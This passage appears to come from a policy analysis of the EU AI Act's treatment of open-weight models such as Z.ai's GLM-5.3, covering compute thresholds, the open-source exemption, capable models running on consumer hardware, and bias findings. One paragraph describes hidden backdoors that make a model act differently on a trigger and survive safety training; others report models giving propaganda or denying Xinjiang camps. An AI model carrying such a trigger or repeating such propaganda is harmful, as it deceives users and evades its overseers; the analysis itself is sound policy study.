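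GLM-5.3 is probably below the compute threshold, in which case Z.ai had no duty to assess this risk. Repealing the open-source exemption would not close that gap, because it comes from the threshold. The exemption does remove the technical file, which is a smaller loss but could help the AI Office notice that a model below the threshold should be designated.

An assessment might not have changed much in this case. Z.ai could have concluded the risk was acceptable, since defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws. If the Commission disagreed, it could order a recall, but that would not erase copies people had already made. A required assessment is most useful before release, when the developer can still change the model or delay publication.

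The number of people who can run capable models without supervision is also growing. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a gaming computer match the performance of the best models within a year.

Some risks come from what developers put into a model. cep's *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, a reply to The Economist, warns of hidden backdoors that make a model behave differently when a certain signal appears, for example during a crisis over Taiwan. Such a backdoor can survive safety training, and the model may still do ordinary tasks well. The warning is about what is technically possible, so buyers in critical industries have reason to take it seriously even without proof that a Chinese model contains such a backdoor.

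The evidence of political bias is firmer. In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) asked models offered by European companies about topics such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. The GLM model on Mistral's platform gave propaganda or refused to answer 64% of the time in Chinese and 47% in English. Running the model in Europe protected customers' data but did not change what it had learned. Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* describes earlier research in which developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove this kind of bias.

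The bias also appears in weights from outside China. When asked in Chinese, Mistral's own Medium model denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers, but it never did so in French or English. The training summary, which exempt providers must still publish, might help outsiders trace the source of such answers. But if an exempt model from a foreign developer with no EU representative caused harm, the AI Office might have nobody in the EU to question.
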